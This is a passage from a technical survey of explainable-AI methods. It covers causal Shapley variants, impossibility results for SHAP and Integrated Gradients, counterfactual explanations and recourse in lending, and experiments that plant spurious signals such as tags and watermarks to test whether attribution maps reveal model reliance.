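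$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid X_j, do(S)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid do(S)\right]$$

where $Y$ is the real outcome and $do(S)$ means that someone has forced the features in $S$ to take their values. It then averages these quantities with the usual Shapley weights.

The intervention matters because glucose is a collider, a variable with two separate causes. Once a doctor observes a high reading, evidence for one cause becomes evidence against the other, even though the causes are independent. If someone could instead force the glucose level to 135, the level would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, and learning about breakfast would reveal nothing about diabetes. Breakfast then scores zero in every context. Knowing about breakfast still raises glucose's score, which includes how informative the reading becomes once the effect of the meal is known.

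| Glucose reading of 135 | 20 units of carbohydrate | 100 units of carbohydrate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of diabetes | 0.999 | 0.003 |
| Conditional Shapley value, glucose | 0.534 | 0.036 |
| Conditional Shapley value, breakfast | 0.315 | −0.183 |
| cc-Shapley value, glucose | 0.534 | 0.036 |
| cc-Shapley value, breakfast | 0 | 0 |

The method also correctly credits both coins, because if one is set to tails, seeing heads on the other raises the probability of a 1 from 1/2 to 1.

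Causal variants of Shapley values can still assign credit wrongly. Martin and Haufe tried several earlier ones on the breakfast example. The method from *Causal Shapley Values* gave breakfast a negative score, because it measures effects on the model's output. Do-Shapley, which counts only features that cause the outcome, gave breakfast zero, but it also gave glucose zero, because a high reading results from diabetes rather than causing it.

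The calculation requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. The data alone usually can't supply one. Breakfast could have a negative score because it suppresses noise or because it prevents the disease, and people judge which is right from what they know about food and blood sugar. Given a graph, an analyst can often estimate the strength of each effect from data, simulate the interventions and fit models to the results. The method also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, which Martin and Haufe describe as typically an oversimplification. Each combination of a feature and a context needs two fitted models, so the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of features. Images pose a further problem because a given pixel has no fixed meaning across pictures.

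Software can recover the graph in special cases. Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features and a kind of noise that makes this possible, then measured how the weight of one feature changed when they added a second. Where the second feature acted mostly as a collider, observing it usually moved the weight far from its stand-alone value, while intervening on it left the weight almost unchanged. They also tested the method on measurements of proteins in cells, where biologists know the graph. Ordinary Shapley values gave one protein, PKC, a mixed or negative association with the target, while cc-Shapley kept the slight positive association that PKC had by itself. This test supports the method less strongly than the simulations do, because it counts agreement with the one-at-a-time scores as a success, and those scores are sometimes wrong.

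The remedy also loses an attractive property of Shapley values, because its scores need not add up to the prediction. For the patient who ate 100 units, the model predicts a risk of 0.3 per cent, far below the average of 15 per cent. The cc-Shapley values are 0.036 for glucose and 0 for breakfast. Neither is negative, so they don't explain the low risk. They describe how the features relate to diabetes, using an ideal predictor rather than a particular trained model. The trained model can therefore use breakfast even though its cc-Shapley value is zero. At a glucose reading of 135, changing the carbohydrate entry from 20 to 100 lowers the predicted risk from 99.9 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

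## Proofs about what attributions and counterfactuals can establish

The misleading Shapley values in the previous section came mostly from models that researchers had constructed or selected for the purpose, but there is no general basis for assuming that SHAP scores are a safe guide to most models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any reasonably flexible class of models, SHAP scores cannot be guaranteed to do better than guessing at how the output responds to a feature near the case at hand.

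### Scores that fit opposite behaviours

The proof covers only how a model's output changes when one feature moves up or down by at most $\delta$ and the others stay fixed. An applicant asks this to learn whether a higher credit score would help, and an auditor asks it to check whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output for the case minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score is what it would receive if its own function were the whole model. With $\Phi_j$ for the score of feature $j$, $\mu$ for the baseline and $\mu_j$ for the baseline values of feature $j$ alone, the conditions are

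$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\left[f(X)\right],$$

$$f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)\;\Rightarrow\;\Phi_j(f,\mu,x)=\Phi(f_j,\mu_j,x_j).$$

The marginal version of SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild smoothness assumptions. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from a reference input to the case being explained. This requires white-box access, so the theorem is not limited to black-box methods. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version of SHAP but did not prove one.

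Together, the conditions fix the score of any feature whose function simply adds to the others:

$$\Phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\left[f_j(X_j)\right].$$

The score compares the output at the case with the average output over the baseline. The formula does not use the slope at the case.

Four models, each with a single feature, show the consequence. The feature ranges from −1 to 1, the baseline distribution is uniform over that range, and the input to explain is 0.5. Each model is linear up to 0.6 and continues as a steeper line above it.

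| Model | Output up to 0.6 | Slope above 0.6 | Output at 0.5 | Average output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x$ | 13.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | $-x$ | −13.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −25 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| D | $x$ | 38.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |

Near the case, A rises and B falls, but both have a score of 0. Multiplying A by 100 would make it 100 times as steep and leave its score at 0. C is flat within 0.1 of the case, but its score is 1. D rises over the entire range, but its score is negative.

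The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour near the case and any score, one can change the function outside that neighbourhood until the average output produces that score. So for any two behaviours a user might want to tell apart, there are two models, one with each behaviour, that have identical scores.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in the language of hypothesis testing. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises with a feature (the null hypothesis) or falls (the alternative), and decides from the scores alone. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both refer to the model on which the user does worst. A and B have the same score, so the user must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability $p$ for each. Specificity is then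 at most $1-p$ and sensitivity at most $p$, which gives

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin achieves 0.5 on both, which is already the best trade-off that the inequality allows.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood of interest (a single training record can be enough). It also assumes that the class of models contains functions like the four above, with any behaviour of interest near the case and straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of modest size satisfy this second assumption. The proof is for continuous features, but Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to features with more than a few distinct values.

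They warn against how a study of cancer trials interpreted SHAP. The study took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. A trial either applies a criterion or drops it, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover this case. The four-feature example in the previous section does cover it, because the fourth feature takes only two values and scores exactly 0 but can still change the output.

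### How often the scores mislead

A guarantee that fails for the worst model in a class might still hold for most of the others. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore drew random models from the family $f(x) = ax^n - x$, which is too simple for the theorem to cover. They fixed $n$ at 2 or more, drew $a$ from a standard normal distribution, and asked how often the score and the slope at $x=1$ have different signs.

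When $n=2$ and the baseline value of $x$ is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the average of $x^2$ is 0.64, so the score is $0.36a-1$, while the slope is $2a-1$. If $a$ lies between 0.5 and about 2.78, the output rises with the feature but the score is negative. About 31 per cent of draws of $a$ fall in that range. By the general result, the share of wrong signs is between a quarter and a half whenever the baseline average of $x^n$ lies between 1/2 and 1.

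The proof also uses a baseline average of 0 for $x$ itself, a condition missing from the statement of the result. If every baseline value were 0.8 instead, the signs would disagree for only about 2 per cent of models. The result therefore shows that a high error rate doesn't require contrived models, but it doesn't show that every reasonable baseline produces a high error rate.

Their experiments used eight standard datasets. Five were tables (wine, credit approval, chess positions, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone), and three were collections of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and drew 20 test examples. For each feature they tested, they made 20 copies of each example, moved the feature by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction, and recorded the actual change in output.

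The experiments tested the scores on two questions. The first was whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it, which matters to someone seeking a better decision. The second was whether the output varied unusually strongly with the feature, above the 80th percentile of a comparison sample, which matters to someone checking whether the model relies on a spurious feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the case) did much better than guessing on some of the tables but also failed on others. On images, every method was close to guessing.

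Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on tabular data may have been simple enough for the slope at a case to indicate how the model behaves nearby. The test also suited methods that measure local change, because it defined the right answer by small changes around the case, whereas SHAP measures the difference from a baseline. The image results are harder to interpret because the SHAP software approximated its scores by hiding groups of pixels, while the questions were about single pixels.

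Methods with more access to the model were not consistently better. LIME needs only queries, yet on some tables it beat Integrated Gradients, which uses the network's internals. On these tasks, what a score measured mattered more than how much access the method had.

### Questions that queries can answer

For a linear model, a reader who knows the baseline can use a feature's attribution to work out how the output responds to that feature. If the baseline is average income and each unit of income adds 2 to the output, an applicant who earns 10 units less than average gets an income attribution of −20. Dividing by −10 gives the slope, 2. A reader who looked only at the minus sign would wrongly conclude that more income lowers the output. If an applicant earns exactly the average, the attribution is 0 and can't be used to find the slope.

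Other assumptions about the model can also restore the link between attribution scores and behaviour, but not every plausible one does. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still holds when there is a limit on how fast the output can change. For small enough changes, the gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while complete and linear methods are still not guaranteed to do so. An auditor without access to gradients can estimate one by changing the feature slightly and comparing the two outputs, if the model returns a numerical score and not just a yes or no.

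For larger changes, they recommend stating the question exactly and querying the model until the answer is clear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether moving a feature up by at most $\delta$ ever raises the output by $\varepsilon$ or more. The auditor tries $n$ random values in that range and flags the feature if any output is higher than the original. If the output never rises at all, the test never raises a false alarm. If the output cannot change by more than $L$ per unit of the feature, Bilodeau and colleagues give the chance of detecting a real effect as

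$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

The fraction is the share of the range in which the output must be higher than the original. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, the fraction is 0.4, and five queries detect the effect 92 per cent of the time. When several features change together, as with the pixels of a watermark, the fraction is raised to the power of the number of features. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries give a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

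That calculation assumes that the higher-output region lies entirely inside the tested range. If the output peaks at a corner of the range, with every feature at its limit, only half of the region's width falls inside the range along each feature. A 90 per cent chance then requires 11 queries with one feature and about 22 million with ten.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of queries needed by any strategy, including one that bases each query on earlier answers and obtains the gradient at every point queried. With the same numbers, any strategy that avoids false alarms and detects 90 per cent of effects needs at least about 900 queries for ten features, or about 940,000 for twenty.

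Without a limit on how fast a model's output can change, no finite number of queries can prove that it ignores a feature. A lender's model could ignore the applicant's district except when income falls between £31,417.20 and £31,417.21. Unless an auditor happens to query that interval, the model's answers will be identical to those of one that never uses the district. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that black-box audits, which make finitely many queries, can guarantee nothing about a system without additional assumptions. They see understanding the model's internal computations as a way to gather evidence that a fault is absent, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this thoroughly for large models.

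The objection rules out claims that a feature never matters, but auditors often need to know only how frequently it does. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 real applications at random, changes the district on each and sees no decision change. If the change would alter at least one decision in a thousand, the auditor would get this result less than 5 per cent of the time. This bound requires no assumption about the model's shape, but it depends on a random sample of real applications, which black-box access alone doesn't supply, and it doesn't apply to applicants unlike those in the sample.

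### Many true counterfactuals for one decision

A counterfactual explanation is not subject to the impossibility theorem, because it gives a specific input and the model's output for that input. Anyone with black-box access can check it with one query. It can still mislead, depending on which of the true counterfactuals the recipient is given and how they interpret it.

Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding their annual income to 8,000 times their years in their current job, and approves anyone who scores at least 72,000. An applicant who earns 40,000 and has been in the job for three years scores 64,000. The lender would have approved this applicant with an income of 48,000, with four years in the job, or with an income of 44,000 and three and a half years in the job. All three statements are true, and so are infinitely many others about combinations of income and years that score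 72,000.

Finding the nearest counterfactual requires an exchange rate between changes in different features, such as income and years of employment. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, observe that explanation methods usually derive this rate from the spread of the training data. In their example, 5,000 of income is equivalent to a year of employment in one lender's data, and 10,000 is in a competitor's. On the first scale, our applicant's missing 8,000 counts as 1.6 years, so the nearest change is one more year in the job. On the second, it counts as 0.8 years, so the nearest change is a higher income. The feature in the explanation changes even though the model and the applicant are the same. Neither scale reflects how hard it is for this applicant to earn more or to wait.

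Models with more features allow many more counterfactuals. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 features. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a model built from decision trees also worked for a logistic regression that reached the same decision. On breast-cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while a random forest with similar accuracy had none.

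Wachter and colleagues regard this variety as useful. Their search can return different counterfactuals from different random starting points, and they propose giving people several because the smallest change isn't always the most helpful. For example, an applicant who cannot wait a year might be able to find extra income.

Some counterfactuals describe people who could not exist. In the law-school example from the first section, Wachter and colleagues coded race as 0 or 1, but the unrestricted search returned values such as 0.3 and −1. Adjusting for the spread of each feature corrected grades that had fallen outside the scale, but race still had to be restricted separately. The network returns a score for any set of numbers, so even these impossible counterfactuals were true of the model. Simple limits can exclude impossible values, but excluding impossible combinations, such as a 25-year-old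 with 20 years in the same job, takes data or knowledge about real applicants.

### When someone acts on a counterfactual

The applicant above might respond to the explanation by finding a job that pays 48,000. The new job resets the length of employment to zero, so the score falls from 64,000 to 48,000 and the lender refuses again. To be approved right after changing jobs, the applicant would need to earn 72,000. If the applicant stays in the current job for six months, the length of employment grows, so a raise of 4,000 is enough, which is half the raise specified in the explanation. This example follows the pattern that Barocas and colleagues describe for income and length of employment. They add that an explanation that mentions only income gives applicants no warning that changing jobs could hurt their chances of approval.

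Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, work out a similar case in which the standard explanation asks for too much. Their lender approves an applicant if

$$\text{salary} + 5 \times \text{bank balance} \ge 225{,}000.$$

Someone with a salary of \$75,000 and a balance of \$25,000 has a total of 200,000, short of the required 225,000. With the balance held fixed, the salary would have to rise to \$100,000. But people in this example save 30 per cent of their salary, so each extra dollar of pay adds 30 cents to the balance and 2.5 to the total. A salary of \$85,000 brings the balance to \$28,000 and the total to 225,000. The raise given in the explanation is therefore two and a half times as large as necessary.

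Karimi and colleagues prove that making the changes in a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the person it describes, and hence the better decision, only if the changed features don't affect other features. Salary fails this condition because it affects the balance. The balance meets it, so an applicant who raises the balance to \$30,000 and changes nothing else will get the loan. Advice that fails the condition can still work, since the applicant who reaches a salary of \$100,000 also gets the loan.

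Their alternative is to search for the set of actions that takes the least effort, instead of the nearest set of feature values, and to calculate how each action would affect other features before querying the model. This requires a complete causal model of how the features influence one another, with no hidden common causes, which an auditor cannot obtain by querying the lender. Noticing an unwanted side effect and correcting it is not enough, because, as *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) points out, each correction may have side effects of its own.

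Wachter and colleagues chose not to use a causal model. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public, and that a counterfactual is useful without one. For example, a refused applicant can use a counterfactual to spot an error in the recorded data. If the lender has entered an income of 30,000 for someone who earns 45,000, correcting the record changes that one entry and nothing in the applicant's life, which is exactly the situation the standard counterfactual describes.

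Casper and colleagues, drawing on the survey by Chou and colleagues, criticize counterfactual algorithms for lacking a causal basis. This criticism is sound when a counterfactual is used as advice about how to live, as the job-change example shows. But it is too broad when applied to what a counterfactual implies about the model, because an auditor can test an entry's effect on the model's output without knowing what causes income in the outside world.

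Advice can also fail for reasons unrelated to causation. Barocas and colleagues point out that lenders regularly retrain their models, so a target may no longer be valid by the time an applicant reaches it. Wachter and colleagues have proposed that the law treat a counterfactual as a binding promise by the lender. A model might also favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long overshoots the target.

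### When the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests

If many explanations are true, someone has to choose among them. A developer debugging a model wants the most informative one. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context and consider post hoc explanations useful there. They contrast it with an adversarial context, such as when a bank refuses an applicant who suspects discrimination. The bank supplies the explanation and has reason to prefer one that the applicant cannot use against it.

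The bank can do this without lying. A second lender could use the same formula for income and years in the job, but deduct 8,000 points from members of one ethnic group and approve scores of at least 64,000. For members of that group, its decisions and every counterfactual that leaves ethnicity unchanged would be the same as the first lender's. A member who earns 40,000 and has been in the job for three years would again need an income of 48,000 or a fourth year. But the second lender would have approved an otherwise identical applicant from outside the group.

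Barocas and colleagues warn that any method that prefers features people can easily change can hide the fact that a decision depended largely on race, and lead the applicant to believe that the outcome was within their control. They also note that the lender chooses which outcome to explain. It could describe how to qualify for a profitable high-interest loan without saying how to qualify for a cheaper one. Giving applicants many more counterfactuals, or a tool for exploring their own, would reduce the lender's power, but it would also gradually reveal the model, which companies want to keep secret.

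Bordt and colleagues argue that no neutral method can settle the choice, because a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision and no single mathematical rule determines how much each feature contributed. They compare the problem to sorting data into clusters, where researchers can reject absurd groupings but often cannot prove that one sensible grouping is more correct than another. The real reason may also be a feature missing from the data. If smoking causes a disease and the data record age but not smoking, smoking cannot appear in an explanation, although age can.

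Their experiments show how much freedom this leaves. They applied four attribution methods to one person's prediction from an income model. SHAP gave the first feature a large share of the credit, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth highest. The choice of model also matters. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ considerably even when they made the same prediction for a person. In a constructed example with two groups of people, changing SHAP's baseline from one group to the whole population moved almost all of the credit from one feature to another. A bank could defend any of these choices as reasonable, and an outsider would struggle to show that it had made them to protect itself.

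The claim that no true reason exists has limits. The effect of a specific change is definite, and querying the model can reveal it. The lender in the first section never used the applicant's district, so an explanation that says changing the district would have changed the decision is false under any method. But there is no unique way to divide credit among the features that do affect the output, or to choose which of several sufficient changes to report.

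Bordt and colleagues conclude from this that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model's decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups on a dataset that the bank did not choose. The examiner would need the same access even to check that an explanation matches the model. Bordt and colleagues leave open how many legally important properties such tests can establish. Applicants usually cannot query the model, so the advice helps them only if a regulator or another examiner with access runs the tests for them.

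## Experiments on models whose important features are known

There is usually no independent record of which features a model used, so its explanations are hard to check. Researchers can create such a record by planting a feature. For example, they might add a hospital tag to every X-ray from one group of patients, train a model until it depends on the tag, and then see whether explanation methods highlight it. They can repeat the test on a model that ignores the tag to see whether the methods still highlight it.

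### Two kinds of ground truth

The ground truth, or known answer, in such an experiment can be about the model or the data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates the features that influence a model's prediction from the features that are responsible for the correct label.

Whether an explanation counts as wrong can depend on whether the ground truth describes the data or the model. For *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) generated 64-pixel images in two classes. A pattern that depended on the class covered the upper left and lower left, and an unrelated disturbance covered the upper left and upper right. Their ground truth described the data, so only pixels with the class pattern counted as important. LIME, SHAP and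 even the classifier's own weights marked the upper right as important, which was a mistake by this standard. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, LIME levelled off at about 0.6. But the upper right is a suppressor, meaning that the classifier uses it to cancel the disturbance in the upper left, so marking it as important correctly describes the model.

One method with a near-perfect score measures how each pixel varies with the model's output across the dataset. It needs only the data and outputs, but it detects only association, so it can't show which pixels the model uses.

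An auditor who wants to know which features a model used needs ground truth about the model. Planting a feature in the training data isn't enough, because the model may not have learned to use it. Experimenters also have to test whether it did.

### Tags, stripes and blur

For *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to judge a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognise ten breeds of dog. In each task they attached a spurious signal to one class, meaning one that predicted the class in the training data but had no meaningful connection to it. The signal was a text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. Among the hand X-rays, for instance, the tag "MGH" marked children who had not reached puberty.

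To test whether a model relied on a signal, the researchers took images that lacked the signal and that the model had not placed in the signal's class. They added the signal and counted how often the model switched to that class. They called a model "spurious" if it switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and "normal" if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time for every signal and every class. The test counts only changes of class, so a normal model's output might still change slightly when the signal is added.

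They then applied four attribution methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network. Each method produces a map of the image in which important pixels are bright. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps using an index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

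Their detection measure compares a spurious model's map of a tagged image with a map that shows only the tag. It applies when a user already suspects the tag and looks for it. A version of their false-alarm measure makes the same comparison for a normal model, where a high value is bad.

| Similarity to a map of the tag alone | Hand: model relies on tag | Hand: normal model | Knee: model relies on tag | Knee: normal model | Dogs: model relies on tag | Dogs: normal model |
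|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag both in models that relied on it and in models that didn't. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better for the normal model than for the spurious one. The index also rises with agreement over the blank area around the tag. This makes any single value hard to interpret, but it affects both columns for a task. The main false-alarm measure, which directly compares the two models' maps of tagged images, ranged from 0.45 to 0.73.

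The cause-for-concern measure covers a user who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. It compares the maps that the spurious and normal models produce for these images. High similarity means the user gets no warning. Guided backpropagation scored 0.64 to 0.75, and the other methods scored 0.32 to 0.42. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reveals an unknown signal. The lower scores indicate weak similarity, so those maps did differ between the models. This difference would rarely help the user, who has only one of the two models and doesn't know what a normal map looks like.

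The methods failed on the blurred background even when the experimenters knew about it. Detection scores fell to between 0.13 and 0.35, and false-alarm scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.73.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class responds to a concept the user defines with example images. Given examples of the tag or the stripes, TCAV detected a model's reliance on them and was less prone to false alarms. It did poorly on the blur, and testing other concepts gave no sign that a spurious signal existed. Software can propose concepts by cutting images into segments, but the software isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images. In their accompanying trial with 200 people, no method led participants who were unaware of the signals to conclusively reject the spurious models either.

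### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In a well-known success for attribution maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) used a map to examine a model that told horses from cars, and it highlighted a photographer's watermark in the images. The watermark was more common in one class, and they concluded that the map had exposed the model's reliance on it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether the map would have highlighted the watermark even if the model had not relied on it.

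They collected 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the first, a translucent logo appeared near the top of 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared on half of the pictures of each animal, so it gave no information about which animal was shown. The third had no logos. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five ways of splitting the data and five random starting points, and tested every network on all three versions. The scores below are the chance, in per cent, that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

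| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks tied to class | Tested with balanced watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to class | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the top row had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. They did best when it indicated the animal and lost 13 points when it no longer did.

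Clark and colleagues then made two copies of each test image, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five attribution methods. These were Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (a version of SHAP that uses gradients), Deconvolution, and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the network's units layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. For comparison, they ran an edge-detection filter on the images, which doesn't involve a model at all. They measured

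$$\text{relative importance} = \frac{\text{average importance of a watermark pixel}}{\text{average importance of a pixel in the whole image}}.$$

Without the watermark, the same area scored close to 1. With it, the averages over cats and dogs were as follows.

| Method | Watermarks tied to class in training | Balanced | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
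| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge filter (no model) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in relative importance ($R^2$), depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been tied to class or balanced during training explained 2 or 3 per cent. For the edge filter, the presence of the watermark explained 39 per cent.

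In images without watermarks, a network that has learned the shortcut can treat the missing watermark as evidence of a cat, since the watermark was always in the same place. If the maps reflected this, the area where it would have been should have scored high for these networks, but it scored between 1.0 and 1.2.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly highlight salient parts of the image, meaning bright or sharply outlined ones, and are largely independent of the model. They got similar results when they placed the watermark at random and when they changed the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Deconvolution was an exception in the lightness experiment. It gave extra importance to altered lightness only in networks for which lightness had been a clue to the class, as it should.

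### Whether the networks reacted to the watermark

A high importance score for an uninformative watermark is a mistake only if the watermark didn't affect the output, and in some of these networks it did. The networks trained without watermarks scored 89.8 on clean images, 87.1 when half of the images had watermarks and 84.7 when most of the dogs and few of the cats did. The further fall in the last test suggests that the watermark tended to push them towards "cat", although the results varied considerably between networks. Their maps also gave the watermark the most importance, which is what a faithful method would produce. When these networks were compared with the other two groups, the training data explained between 3 and 33 per cent of the variation in importance, so the maps depended to some extent on the model.

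The evidence about the balanced networks is less clear. Their accuracy hardly changed when watermarks appeared, but a network can stay accurate by using the watermark's pixels to correct for the brightening of the animal underneath. Changing one of those pixels would then change the output. Clark and colleagues already have each test image with and without the watermark, so comparing the networks' outputs on these pairs would show how much the watermark changes them.

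Even so, it was hard to tell from the maps which networks used the watermark as a shortcut. When the watermark was no longer linked to the class, accuracy fell by 13 points in the networks with the shortcut and barely changed in the balanced group, yet the two groups' maps were nearly the same. This may be partly because Clark and colleagues dropped the plus and minus signs from the scores. In a network with the shortcut, the watermark should push consistently towards "dog", and signed scores might show this. The groups' averages did differ slightly and reliably in the expected direction, but an auditor with only one network couldn't make that comparison.

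Another experiment by Clark and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the view that the maps describe what the networks learned. They reversed the colour code, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were just as accurate. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark less importance than the same area in pictures without it. Integrated Gradients did the same for the two groups of networks trained with watermarks.

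Integrated Gradients multiplies a pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from a baseline, here an input of zeros. Zero means black under the usual code and white under the reversed one, so a bright pixel with the value 0.9 has a multiplier of 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. A pale watermark likewise differs much less from a white baseline than from a black one. The apparent preference for salient features is therefore partly a consequence of the baseline.

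### Internal access did not prevent the errors

All the attribution methods in these two studies need white-box access, because they use a network's gradients or pass values backwards through its layers. Their failures therefore can't be due to limited access. The studies are also only indirect evidence about LIME and the query-based versions of SHAP, which don't use a network's internals.

The researchers learned which networks relied on the signal by changing inputs and looking at the outputs. An auditor with black-box access and a set of labelled images could do the same. These simple queries showed the reliance more clearly than methods that use the network's internals. However, the researchers knew which signal to test because they had planted it, while auditors often turn to an attribution map because they don't know what to test.

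Methods with the same access to a model can perform very differently. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, added a small patch of noise to chest X-rays of people without pneumonia and trained a network to detect the disease. When they moved the patch to the X-rays with pneumonia, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 0, so the network relied on the patch. For each method, they then selected as many top-scoring pixels as the patch contained and measured their overlap with it, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. SmoothGrad scored 0.045. GradCAM scored 0.000 because it could not highlight pixels near the edge of the image. FullGrad, which also uses gradients, scored 0.528, so it recovered roughly 70 per cent of the patch even though the patch was barely visible.

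Bhalla and colleagues did better still by changing the network. They looked for the smallest part of each image that preserves the output when a plain colour covers the rest, then retrained the network so that covering the rest doesn't change its output. The resulting maps scored 0.821, or about 90 per cent of the patch. The retrained network agreed with the original on every X-ray, but such agreement doesn't generally prove that two models use the same features, as the lender's four rules showed. The procedure also requires the training data and full access to the model.

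### Results on tables and drawings

Tests on tables of numbers, the usual form of data in lending, cover black-box methods and have produced some of the most favourable results. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) used generated data with 20 features, of which five or six determined the class and the rest were random noise. In the simplest dataset, the class depended on a weighted sum of five features. LIME's top five features for each case included, on average, 92 per cent of the formula's top five for that case, compared with 80 per cent for a version of SHAP that uses a network's internals and 69 per cent for Integrated Gradients. LIME fits a linear formula, so this dataset suited it. The other two datasets contained curves or products of features, and LIME did worst of all the methods on both.

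| Share of importance given to noise features, per cent | Weighted sums | Curves and products | Mainly products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit for every feature | 75 | 75 | 70 |
| LIME | 17 | 62 | 63 |
| SHAP | 16 | 41 | 50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 25 | 45 | 53 |
| AGOP-IxG | 7 | 24 | 40 |

AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, filters out directions in which the network's gradients are usually small across the training data. This also requires access to the network's internals.

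These figures don't show how much of the credit was wrong. Katakam's ground truth comes from the formula used to generate the data, and the class labels included random errors. The networks fitted their training labels perfectly, so they had memorised some of those errors and may have used the noise features to do so. If they did, a method that credits those features describes the network correctly but scores lower on the test.

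Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this problem by taking their ground truth from the model. They use computer-drawn birds whose species depends on parts such as the beak, wings and tail. To measure a part's importance, they erase it and record how far the model's output falls. The training data also include birds with missing parts, so the model is used to such pictures. They reduce the birds to black-and-white silhouettes, and also turn each outline into a sequence of distances from the centre. A third test uses a table with three features.

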